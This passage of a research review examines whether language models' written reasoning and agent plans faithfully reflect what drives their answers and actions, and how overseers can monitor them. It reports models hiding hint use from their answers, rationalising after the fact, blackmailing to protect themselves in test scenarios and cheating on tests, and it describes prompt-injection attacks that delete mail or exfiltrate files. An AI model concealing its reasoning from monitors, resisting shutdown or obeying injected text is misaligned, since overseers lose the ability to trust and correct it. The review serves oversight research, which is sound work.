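In language models, the strongest evidence is for hidden plans that cover a word or a short phrase, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse. None of these experiments has found a hidden representation that controls a multi-step strategy, such as gaining access to a system, disabling a check and then covering it up. The methods would have trouble finding one, because nearly all of them need a particular output token whose cause they can trace.

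Probes of longer reasoning also suggest that models plan only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict the tokens of a chain of thought from earlier activations. Even in models trained on the tasks, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two steps. The probes found longer foresight only in tasks with a regular structure, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. On other tasks, probes early in the reasoning found no precise plan for the rest of it.

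The choice of models also limits this evidence. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and they note that researchers lack public transcoders for large models. Ma and Rui extended causal tests to 70 billion parameters in May 2026, but only for rhymes. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model, but it was Anthropic's lightweight one and dates from October 2024.

The newest evidence from a larger commercial model also dates from May 2026, when Anthropic obtained a readable description of a rhyme plan in Claude Opus 4.6. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic's NLAs Reveal Claude Planned Rhymes During Couplet Completion*, Anthropic has also used the method in safety tests of that model and of Mythos Preview. But a description of an activation doesn't by itself show that the model acts on what is described. There appear to be no comparable public experiments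 on frontier models writing articles, answers or code.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a way to look for goals that no single word reveals. Researchers could find a direction in the activations that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and trace the causes of that direction instead of the causes of a token. Hanna and Ameisen say that researchers have rarely tried this. Researchers would still have to decide beforehand which action to investigate.

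## Text experiments: whether written reasoning drives the answer or justifies it

Researchers can intervene on written reasoning without special tools, by editing the text and letting the model continue from it. In an editing test, they cut, corrupt or replace the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In a hint test, they add a clue to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Editing tests measure whether the text affects the answer, while hint tests measure whether the text reveals something else that did. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, since its answer may depend on every step of its reasoning while the reasoning omits what led the model to take those steps.

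### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) set out four editing tests that later studies still use. A 175-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, writing about four sentences of reasoning before each answer.

In the first test, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model already gave its final answer at that point, it did not need the remaining sentences. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three collections of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a collection of algebra problems.

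The second test inserts a mistake into the model's written reasoning and lets the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four, so the share with at least four is 0.30 × 0.24, or 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning but not in the question. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It had followed the corrupted text even though the correct figure was still in the prompt.

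The other two tests check for hidden reasoning. Replacing the written reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not simply using the extra tokens for unwritten computation. Having a language model reword the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against hidden information in the phrasing. Neither result is guaranteed to hold for other models, and the models that Wu and colleagues trained on zero-padded multiplication did learn to use padding.

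How much a model's answers depended on its written reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than on any other task except AQuA. On most tasks, larger models depended on their reasoning less than smaller ones did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that models rely on the reasoning more when they have trouble answering without it.

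The form of the reasoning also affects how much the answer depends on it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting the written reasoning changed answers most often when the model had split the question into sub-questions and answered each one separately.

A model can reach the same answer without its written reasoning, yet change that answer when the reasoning is replaced with a misleading argument. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested both cases on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on questions about whether a historical statement contains an anachronism, a misleading argument changed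 more than half of the answers in every model. An overseer may therefore be able to redirect a model by rewriting its plan, even if the model would have acted the same way without the original plan.

### Planting a hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the hint test to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues. They added cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning.

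Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. These included a user's or expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual pattern marking one option, and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still be incomplete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

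Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the acknowledgment rate better than size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge following an earlier answer of their own, at 35.5%.

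These percentages depend partly on who or what judges the text. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on the hint. In a study of DeepSeek-R1 that Young cites, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Some of these rates are low, but training for reasoning appears to have raised them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models, and suggested that rewarding models by fixed rules may encourage this.

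### What reaches the visible answer

Reasoning models produce a thinking text, which often runs to thousands of tokens, and an answer, which the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". The search covered 10,506 cases in which the 12 models gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
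|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions it | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| Thinking text omits it | 48 | 1,236 |

The thinking text mentioned the hint in 9,222 of these cases, and the answer omitted it in 5,820 of those. A monitor that read only the answers would therefore miss 63% of the hints that the thinking text acknowledged. The 5,820 cases are 55.4% of all cases, a figure sometimes mistaken for that share. In another 11.8% of all cases, neither text mentioned the hint, so a monitor that read both would have missed it too.

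A mention appeared only in the thinking text in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained any of the words.

Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. The strongly affected models most often answered with a single letter, which leaves out all the reasoning, not just the hint. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, decided to go with C and then answered "C".

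The word search is also crude, because it counts "source", "pattern" and "consistent" as signs of a hint, and a long thinking text is more likely than a short answer to contain such words by chance. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any that some models might have given without it.

A few cases are more serious. On a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text contained a medical reason for option B, but the hint favoured D. The visible answer gave a reason for D that appeared nowhere in the thinking text: diabetes dilutes the urine and so reduces mineral deposits. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes wrote instructions to itself about what to leave out of the answer. In such cases, a monitor that reads only the answer gets a false account of how the model reached it.

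### Hints that act through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned hint as proof that the reasoning is unfaithful. A transformer's computation is spread over many activations, so a short text has to leave most of it out, and it can do so without being false.

They first reproduced the usual result. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. Then they replaced those chains of thought with an ellipsis. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The models had therefore used some of the text that the hint test classed as unfaithful.

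They also sampled reasoning repeatedly for the same prompt. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it rose to nearly 90% in Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 50% in the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark. An overseer could use repeated sampling to uncover some omitted influences, but apparently not the ones that models rarely mention.

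Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* how a hint can affect a model's answer through its written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. They chose 40 questions on which a hint had made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at least ten percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, first with the opening sentence of that reasoning, then with the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

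The hinted answer became more common as Macar and colleagues added sentences, usually gradually and not because of any single step. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, its influence must have come through the text. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. They call this nudged reasoning. The hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders, even though every sentence may look reasonable.

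This counters the claim that such text has no effect on the answer, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs to know about the hint. If a coding agent relies on a leaked answer key, a monitor has to detect the key, even if each written step helps produce the final program. The gradual effect also makes detection harder, because there may be no single suspicious sentence.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

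If a model has already settled on an answer, its activations may reveal this before its text does. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such early commitment in DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer from partial reasoning in three ways:

- a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far
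- an instruction that made the model stop and answer at once
- a CoT monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and reported whether it had settled on an answer

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the two slopes differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the monitor lagged somewhat behind the probe even on the harder questions.

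One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

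The comparison shows that the text can be a poor guide to how certain a model already is, but not that a reader learns nothing from it until late. The researchers let the monitor abstain so that it would not answer from its own knowledge. On an easy question, a capable monitor could often have predicted the answer without reading any reasoning. It is also not deceptive for a model to keep checking a likely answer.

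Changes of mind in the text were more informative. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation in about 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. On a Python question, the probe's prediction and the answer in the text both switched when the reasoning mentioned a difference between versions of the language. But whether the activations or the text changed first varied between models and datasets.

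Cox and colleagues found early commitment in much smaller models. They trained probes to predict a model's answer from its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The probes' AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, was at least 0.988 on the anachronism questions but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Averaged over the five models, written reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point on the anachronism questions and about ten on logical deduction. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) report that similar early probes can predict when a model will follow a hint and write reasoning that justifies the answer without mentioning the hint.

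Editing, forced-answer and probe experiments all indicate that written reasoning matters more when the model can't answer without it. But which questions require written reasoning depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that the smallest models in the DeepSeek-R1 family settled on answers later than the full model did on the same MMLU questions. A task that requires one model to reason in text may therefore not require its successor to do so.

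### Working backward from a suggested answer

An early answer can also determine the reasoning that follows. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for floor(5 × cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. In its reasoning, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the answer of 4.

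The attribution graph shows that the model worked backward from the suggested answer to get the cosine value of 0.8, although it wrote the steps in the opposite order. Features for the suggested 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 0.8, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a newsletter article about the study, describes two comparisons. On a simpler problem, the graph matched the written steps. On the hard problem without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it was using a calculator, but the graph showed it was guessing. An overseer who reads only the text might find all three calculations equally convincing.

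This is backward planning in an argument, with the suggested 4 as the target instead of a rhyme word. The evidence is in one respect stronger than in most of the rhyme experiments, because the middle step has exactly the value the ending requires. The target is also easier to find than "rabbit" was, because the user wrote it in the prompt. A monitor with the prompt could recheck the cosine or ask the question again without the suggestion.

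Steering gives further evidence that an answer in the activations can shape the text. Cox and colleagues took the direction their probes used to distinguish "yes" from "no" and added it to the model's activations as it wrote. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. One model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer to match. In other cases, the model wrote true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

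The invented premise suggests that a latent plan can shape the explicit one. But Cox and colleagues steered at every token, including those of the answer, so some of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. Strong steering also produced incoherent reasoning. In their one test on a reasoning model, they could sometimes read the answer in advance but had little success changing it. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a case study. These experiments show that models can write an argument to fit an answer, but not how often they do so unprompted.

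### Sentences that redirect the reasoning

Text can also shape what a model does next. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each sentence matters in the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model. It used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult maths problems, which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

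For a sentence S, they generated 100 continuations that kept S and 100 that restarted just before it. From the second group, they used only those whose replacement for S had a clearly different meaning. They then compared the final answers in the two groups using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the answers had the same distribution in both groups, S made no difference to the final answer.

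Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had more effect than those that recalled facts or did calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started with five digits of four bits each, which gives 20. As it continued with this approach, its chance of reaching the right answer fell. In the thirteenth sentence, it switched to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of success rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits because the leading 6 is written as 110, not 0110.

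If the model had been forced to answer immediately after the thirteenth sentence, that sentence would have seemed unimportant, because the model still had to do the conversion. This kind of test makes calculations seem to matter most, even when an earlier plan made them almost inevitable. It can detect an answer the model already has, but it may miss the value of a plan the model has not yet carried out.

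The design also addresses the possibility that a latent plan caused both the sentence and the answer, while the sentence itself did nothing. Both groups of continuations started from the same text, and therefore from the same activations, so they shared any latent plan formed earlier. They differed only in which sentence the model happened to sample, though a latent plan may still have made one sentence more likely than another. The study's main limits are that it was small and used problems whose outcome was in doubt, where a single sentence is most likely to change the outcome.

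*Thought Branches*, by the same researchers, moves from maths to decisions, using scenarios in which a model acting for a company can blackmail someone to protect itself. Four reasoning models sometimes wrote sentences about their own survival before resorting to blackmail. Removing these sentences hardly changed the outcome (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), and the models seldom wrote them again. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, because the models often restated the plan later. When the plan stayed out of the text, the outcome changed more.

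Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations than to causes. They probably overestimate the effect of plans. To measure what happens when a plan is removed completely, they kept only the continuations in which it never reappeared, but a model that has turned away from blackmail for some other reason will also not write a plan for it. By their simpler measure, which ignores whether a removed sentence returns, every type of sentence was about equally important.

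The same study found that careless editing can make reasoning seem less influential than it is. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had average effects close to zero. When the researchers sampled from the model until it produced a sentence with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some targets blackmail disappeared. Models often ignored or quickly reversed insertions that did not fit the surrounding text.

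### Kambhampati's objection

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long doubted that language models can plan. Maar and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by him and his colleagues that a system which takes the same time over every token cannot by itself be reasoning in a principled way. Written reasoning weakens this argument because a model can spend more tokens on a harder problem. Maar and colleagues add that people also use limited, rough methods to plan their speech.

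Kambhampati also objects to treating the intermediate text as the model's reasons. Training rewards text that leads to correct answers, but it doesn't require the words to mean to the model what they mean to a reader. A passage that resembles a person's thinking may just be a useful prompt for the next passage.

The ordinary meaning of the text does seem to matter. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, while inserting a false figure could change the answer. If the words had been a code unrelated to their meaning, rewording them would probably have lowered accuracy. Boppana and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers usually encourages text that is relevant and true, but not text that is brief or that reveals an early commitment. We should therefore expect reasoning to be mostly on topic but a poor record of when the model settled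 on an answer.

A second reply accepts the objection but holds that monitoring can work anyway. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can help a monitor detect misconduct even if it doesn't exactly mirror the computation inside the model. A written plan to threaten an executive warrants an alarm whatever the words represent inside the model. The objection is stronger when an overseer reads motives into the text. An overseer who took the sentences about survival at face value, for example, would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

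### Outlines that constrain, predict or mislead

These experiments edit reasoning about questions, calculations and decisions, but none edits the outline of a long document and measures whether the draft follows it. The closest equivalents are the sentences that set out a plan in the maths and blackmail studies. A direct test would replace one section of a model's own outline for a report with a plausible alternative, then compare drafts written from the two outlines.

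If the draft changes to match an edited outline, the outline constrains the draft, as the decision to convert to decimal constrained the calculation that followed. An overseer can then prevent a problem by correcting the outline before the model starts the draft.

An outline can also predict the draft without causing it, if the prompt or a latent plan produced both. The draft would then match the original outline but stay much the same after the outline was edited. An overseer could still use the outline to anticipate the draft, as with a probe that reads information the model does not use, but could not fix the draft by correcting the outline. The outline might also stop being a good predictor if developers trained the model to write outlines that reviewers approve of, since the model could learn to do that without changing its drafts.

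A written plan can constrain a model's work and still mislead a reader about what the model will do or why. Suppose a coding agent plans to rewrite a function and then run the tests, and does so, but the new function only returns the values that the tests expect. Editing the plan would change the code, which would show that the plan matters but not that it omits the cheating. To detect the omission, researchers would have to combine the edit with a hint test, for example by making the expected values available in some runs and checking whether the plan mentions them.

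## Agent records: whether agents follow, or are held to, their plans

An agent that uses tools leaves a record of the files it opens, the commands it runs and the messages it sends. Researchers can compare this record with the agent's written plan to find out whether the agent carried out the plan.

### From a request to a list of steps

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to email and a calendar to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use this request to illustrate the plan-then-execute scaffold, which would handle it roughly as follows:

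1. The planner receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails or calendar entries.
2. It lists every tool call in advance: read today's calendar, then send an email to John Doe's address, with a blank where the text will go.
3. A person or a program may check the list. A program could, for example, reject any plan that sends private data outside the company.
4. The executor reads the calendar.
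5. It writes the email from the calendar entries and sends it to the address in the plan.
6. The software stops at the end of the list.

In the secure version that Del Rosario and colleagues recommend, nothing can change the list of steps once execution begins. Other versions let the planner revise the remaining steps when something goes wrong.

A ReAct agent would read the calendar first and choose its next action only after seeing the entries. It can therefore adapt to what it finds, such as an empty calendar. But an overseer can't review the second action before the agent takes the first, because the agent hasn't chosen it yet. The entries can also influence what the agent chooses, which is dangerous if a stranger wrote them.

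An agent can also have a written plan that no software enforces, so there are three arrangements to compare:

- An advisory plan is part of the prompt. A developer writes it once for a whole class of tasks.
- A declared plan is one that the model writes for the task at hand. The model can reread it while working, but nothing makes the model keep to it.
- An enforced plan controls the software, which carries out the steps on the list and no others.

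### Advisory plans in coding agents

Liu and colleagues measured how closely coding agents followed the advisory plan of navigating, reproducing, patching and validating. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model search, edit and test code. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all much weaker than today's best. Most runs were on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub.

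A program assigned each action to a phase. It counted opening files as navigation and editing the application as patching. It counted writing or running new tests as reproduction if this happened before the first edit, and as validation if it happened after. Two of the researchers classified 320 of the actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program's.

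The compliance score combines three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan, divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together.

The score is the cube root of their product:

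compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity).

In one run, the agent wrote reproduction tests in its first four steps and began to navigate only at step 5. It then patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. The run contains all four planned phases and no others, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Navigation came too late, but the other three phases are in the planned sequence, so order is 3/4. The score is ∛0.75, or about 0.91, even though the agent did not fix the bug.

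Leaving out a phase lowers the score more than moving one. Another agent read some files, edited the code and submitted its work without any tests. Its coverage is 2/4, and its order is also 2/4 because the formula divides by all four planned phases. Its score is ∛(0.5 × 0.5 × 1), or about 0.63.

The score covers the outline of an agent's work but not its content, so an agent that validates its patch with a test that cannot fail scores the same as one that tests it properly. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal rather than maximising it in training, arguing that an agent may have good reason to adapt its plan. Overseers also face the risk that training for a high score would teach agents to carry out each phase only superficially.

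### Habits from training

The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others, mostly by running the code's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no phases but often skipped or reordered them. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan least.

GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. As a result, its failed runs complied slightly more than its successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs complied significantly more. Low compliance can therefore mean that an agent is going wrong, or just that its task is easy.

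High compliance doesn't prove that the agent is following the plan, either. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the prompt, Devstral-small still went through the same four phases in most runs. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped the reproduction phase, and the two DeepSeek models mostly only navigated and patched. A plan that matches a model's habits will predict its behaviour well even if the plan has no effect on the model.

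All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and larger for the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1 lost the most, although it had complied with the plan least, so a plan can apparently help a model that doesn't follow it closely.

Without the plan, each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. Much of this was chance, since only 4 to 16 such bugs per model remained after repeated runs. In these cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models may have seen some of the solutions in training.

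### Changing the advisory plan

Liu and colleagues also edited the plan, as other researchers have edited reasoning text. They tested six variants in addition to the standard plan and no plan. Two left out a phase, two added one, one put patching before reproduction, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway, but less consistently than with no plan, and both models fixed notably fewer bugs. Leaving out validation greatly reduced GPT-5 mini's success, because it relied on that phase to catch incorrect patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan.

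DeepSeek-R1's results are poor evidence for that conclusion, because its failures seem to reflect how it works with this scaffold more than how it plans. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool calls on 349 problems, and many of those runs ended early. The same thing happened on 413 problems when the plan merely asked for a summary at the end.

Adding sensible steps to a plan could also make performance worse. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when the plan started with running the existing tests, probably because the long test output distracted it. When the plan put patching the bug before reproducing it, DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from reading files to editing them, but Devstral-small kept to its usual order. An overseer who corrects an advisory plan therefore can't assume that the agent will follow the correction.

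Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs and made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues think the plan loses influence as file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning accumulate after it. Reminders are easy to add, but they only make the plan harder to overlook.

Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that models are less likely to have seen in training. The agents spent most of their effort navigating and patching, and often never reached validation. Liu and colleagues measured this on only 31 problems, which they chose because at least one of the models could solve them. Compliance might be even lower on problems that none of them could solve.

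### Plans that models declare

In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested whether models follow a plan more closely when they wrote it themselves (*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*). They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, two collections of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

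Each model wrote a plan and then worked as an ordinary ReAct agent with the plan in its input. A program matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as preserved only if every step it could check appeared in the right order, but it allowed extra actions between them. In one example, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent had to try two countertops before it found the mug, and the program still counted the plan as preserved.

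| Tasks | Runs that preserved the declared plan |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22% to 27% |
| Mind2Web | 28% to 45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12% to 25% |
| WebArena | 42% to 68% |

The ranges cover the three models. The paper's summary gives 22% to 45% for the first three sets of tasks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench.

The models preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they preserved 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. An all-or-nothing test makes some decline inevitable. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step, it would preserve 0.8⁵, or 33%, of five-step plans and 0.8⁷, or 21%, of seven-step plans. DeepSeek's results are close to these figures. Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%, much more steeply than a constant rate per step would produce.

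These figures are only approximate, because it is hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan written in free text. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed 71% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other. Liu and colleagues got near-perfect agreement because they asked a much easier question, whether an action belonged to one of a few broad phases.

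Most of these departures are probably innocent, because an ALFWorld agent writes its plan before it knows where things are and often has to improvise. Departures are therefore nearly useless as a warning sign. An alarm for every failure to preserve the declared plan would have gone off in almost three-quarters or more of the ALFWorld runs, although nobody had given these agents a reason to misbehave.

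Declaring a plan also had little effect on the agents' performance, changing the share of completed tasks by between −2.4 and +4.4 percentage points compared with the same models working without a plan. Performance improved much more when Oota and colleagues replaced the ReAct loop with software built around the type of plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% when it only declared a plan to 92% with the best of these programs.

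That program writes several plans, tries each from a fresh start and keeps the most promising attempt, so it gets more chances to succeed. Extra attempts explain a small part of the gain, since a ReAct agent that also got three attempts and the same method of choosing among them reached only 53%. But trying several plans requires an environment that the software can reset, so it doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

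### Letting a model judge adherence

Rules that match steps to actions can't distinguish a sensible change of plan from a careless one. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used a language model to make this judgment instead. Their Goal-Plan-Action framework has separate judges for different kinds of failure. For example, one assesses the quality of the plan and another assesses whether the agent followed it, so a good plan can score highly for quality even if the agent ignores it.

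The adherence judge reads the whole record, finds the plan and gives the agent a score from 0 to 3. An agent gets a 3 if it completes every step in full and departs from the plan only when it explains why and the cause is unforeseen and external. It gets a 0 if it skips, reorders or replaces several steps without really trying to explain why. In one failure, the agent planned to find a climate report with a search tool but instead tried to open a file whose name it had guessed.

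Allowing for an agent's explanations makes the score fairer, but it also lets the agent's writing influence the score. A model that can rationalise an answer can presumably rationalise a departure from its plan. The rules that Liu and colleagues used ignore explanations, so they penalise sensible changes, but an agent can't improve its score by rationalising.

When an agent replans, the judge compares the actions before the first revision with the original plan, and each later action with the plan current at the time. This is reasonable for the research agent that Jia and colleagues studied, in which one part wrote a new plan after every few tool calls. But an agent could get a high adherence score by revising its plan each time it was about to depart from it. Overseers therefore need to read the score alongside the plan-quality judge's verdict, which covers whether each revision was justified.

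Results from Oota and colleagues show how much this way of counting can matter, since a plan that changes to fit events is easier to complete. On ALFWorld, one of their programs, which revises the remaining plan after each step as needed, completed 100% of its planned steps with all three models. A program with a fixed plan completed 86% to 93%.

Jia and colleagues tested the judges on 59 records in which experts had marked 281 errors. Of these errors, 65 were adherence failures, in which the agent departed from a plan, and 14 were bad plans, though an error could belong to more than one category. The experts rated 52 of the 65 adherence failures as high-impact.

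The adherence judge caught 89% of the failures that experts had marked in this category, but only 52% of the errors it flagged matched one of theirs. Jia and colleagues found that some of the apparent false alarms were real errors the experts had missed, so its true precision is probably higher than 52%. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with a person's.

The method needs a visible plan. Jia and colleagues could not judge adherence on two of their three datasets, because one agent wrote no high-level plan and the other's planning steps did not appear in the record. If a developer hides or removes an agent's plan to save space, overseers cannot use this method to check whether the agent followed it.

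### Plans that software enforces

Security researchers have the strongest reason to hold agents to their plans. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably resist such attacks. They propose restricting agents so that untrusted text cannot trigger any harmful action after an agent has read it.

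An enforced plan achieves part of this. In the calendar example, the planner chooses both tool calls before any calendar entries reach it. An entry containing the words "delete all emails" can't add a deletion to the list, even if the model that reads it treats those words as an instruction, because ordinary software enforces the list.

In a stricter design, the model writes its plan as a short computer program. For the same request, the program would read the calendar into a variable x, have a second language model format x, and email the result to John Doe. The second model handles the untrusted text but has no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern code-then-execute and cite CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, as an example. A related pattern keeps the planning model from seeing untrusted text. The planning model can pass x between tools, but only conventional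 software can look up what x contains.

In all these designs, untrusted text can still affect what happens inside a step. The attacker can't add a step to the calendar plan but can change the body of the email. The recipient is safe only because the plan names him. If the user asks the assistant to notify "my regular collaborators", the addresses have to come from the mailbox, where an attacker may be able to influence them.

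An attacker can do more damage when the plan's steps are broader. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that replies to a message from an attacker. Hidden instructions in the message could make the assistant search for confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. In another example, a file assistant's plan allows only the commands for finding and moving files. An injected instruction could make the assistant use those approved commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

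These designs don't address danger from the model itself, but the same limit applies there. Enforcement has one clear benefit in that case, which is that the overseer can read the complete list of actions before any of them takes effect. But a step such as "edit the code" lets the model write almost anything, including code that cheats on its tests. An overseer learns most from an enforced plan when its steps are narrow and specify details such as the recipient of an email.

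### What a fixed plan costs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the loss of usefulness without measuring it. They expect little loss for an email assistant, because a message's contents should rarely determine which actions it takes. A database assistant would lose more, because it could no longer look at a query's results and decide whether they answered the question. For a software-engineering agent, they suggest isolating the model that reads untrusted text and do not list a fixed plan as an option. Such an agent usually has to read the code before it can decide what to do.

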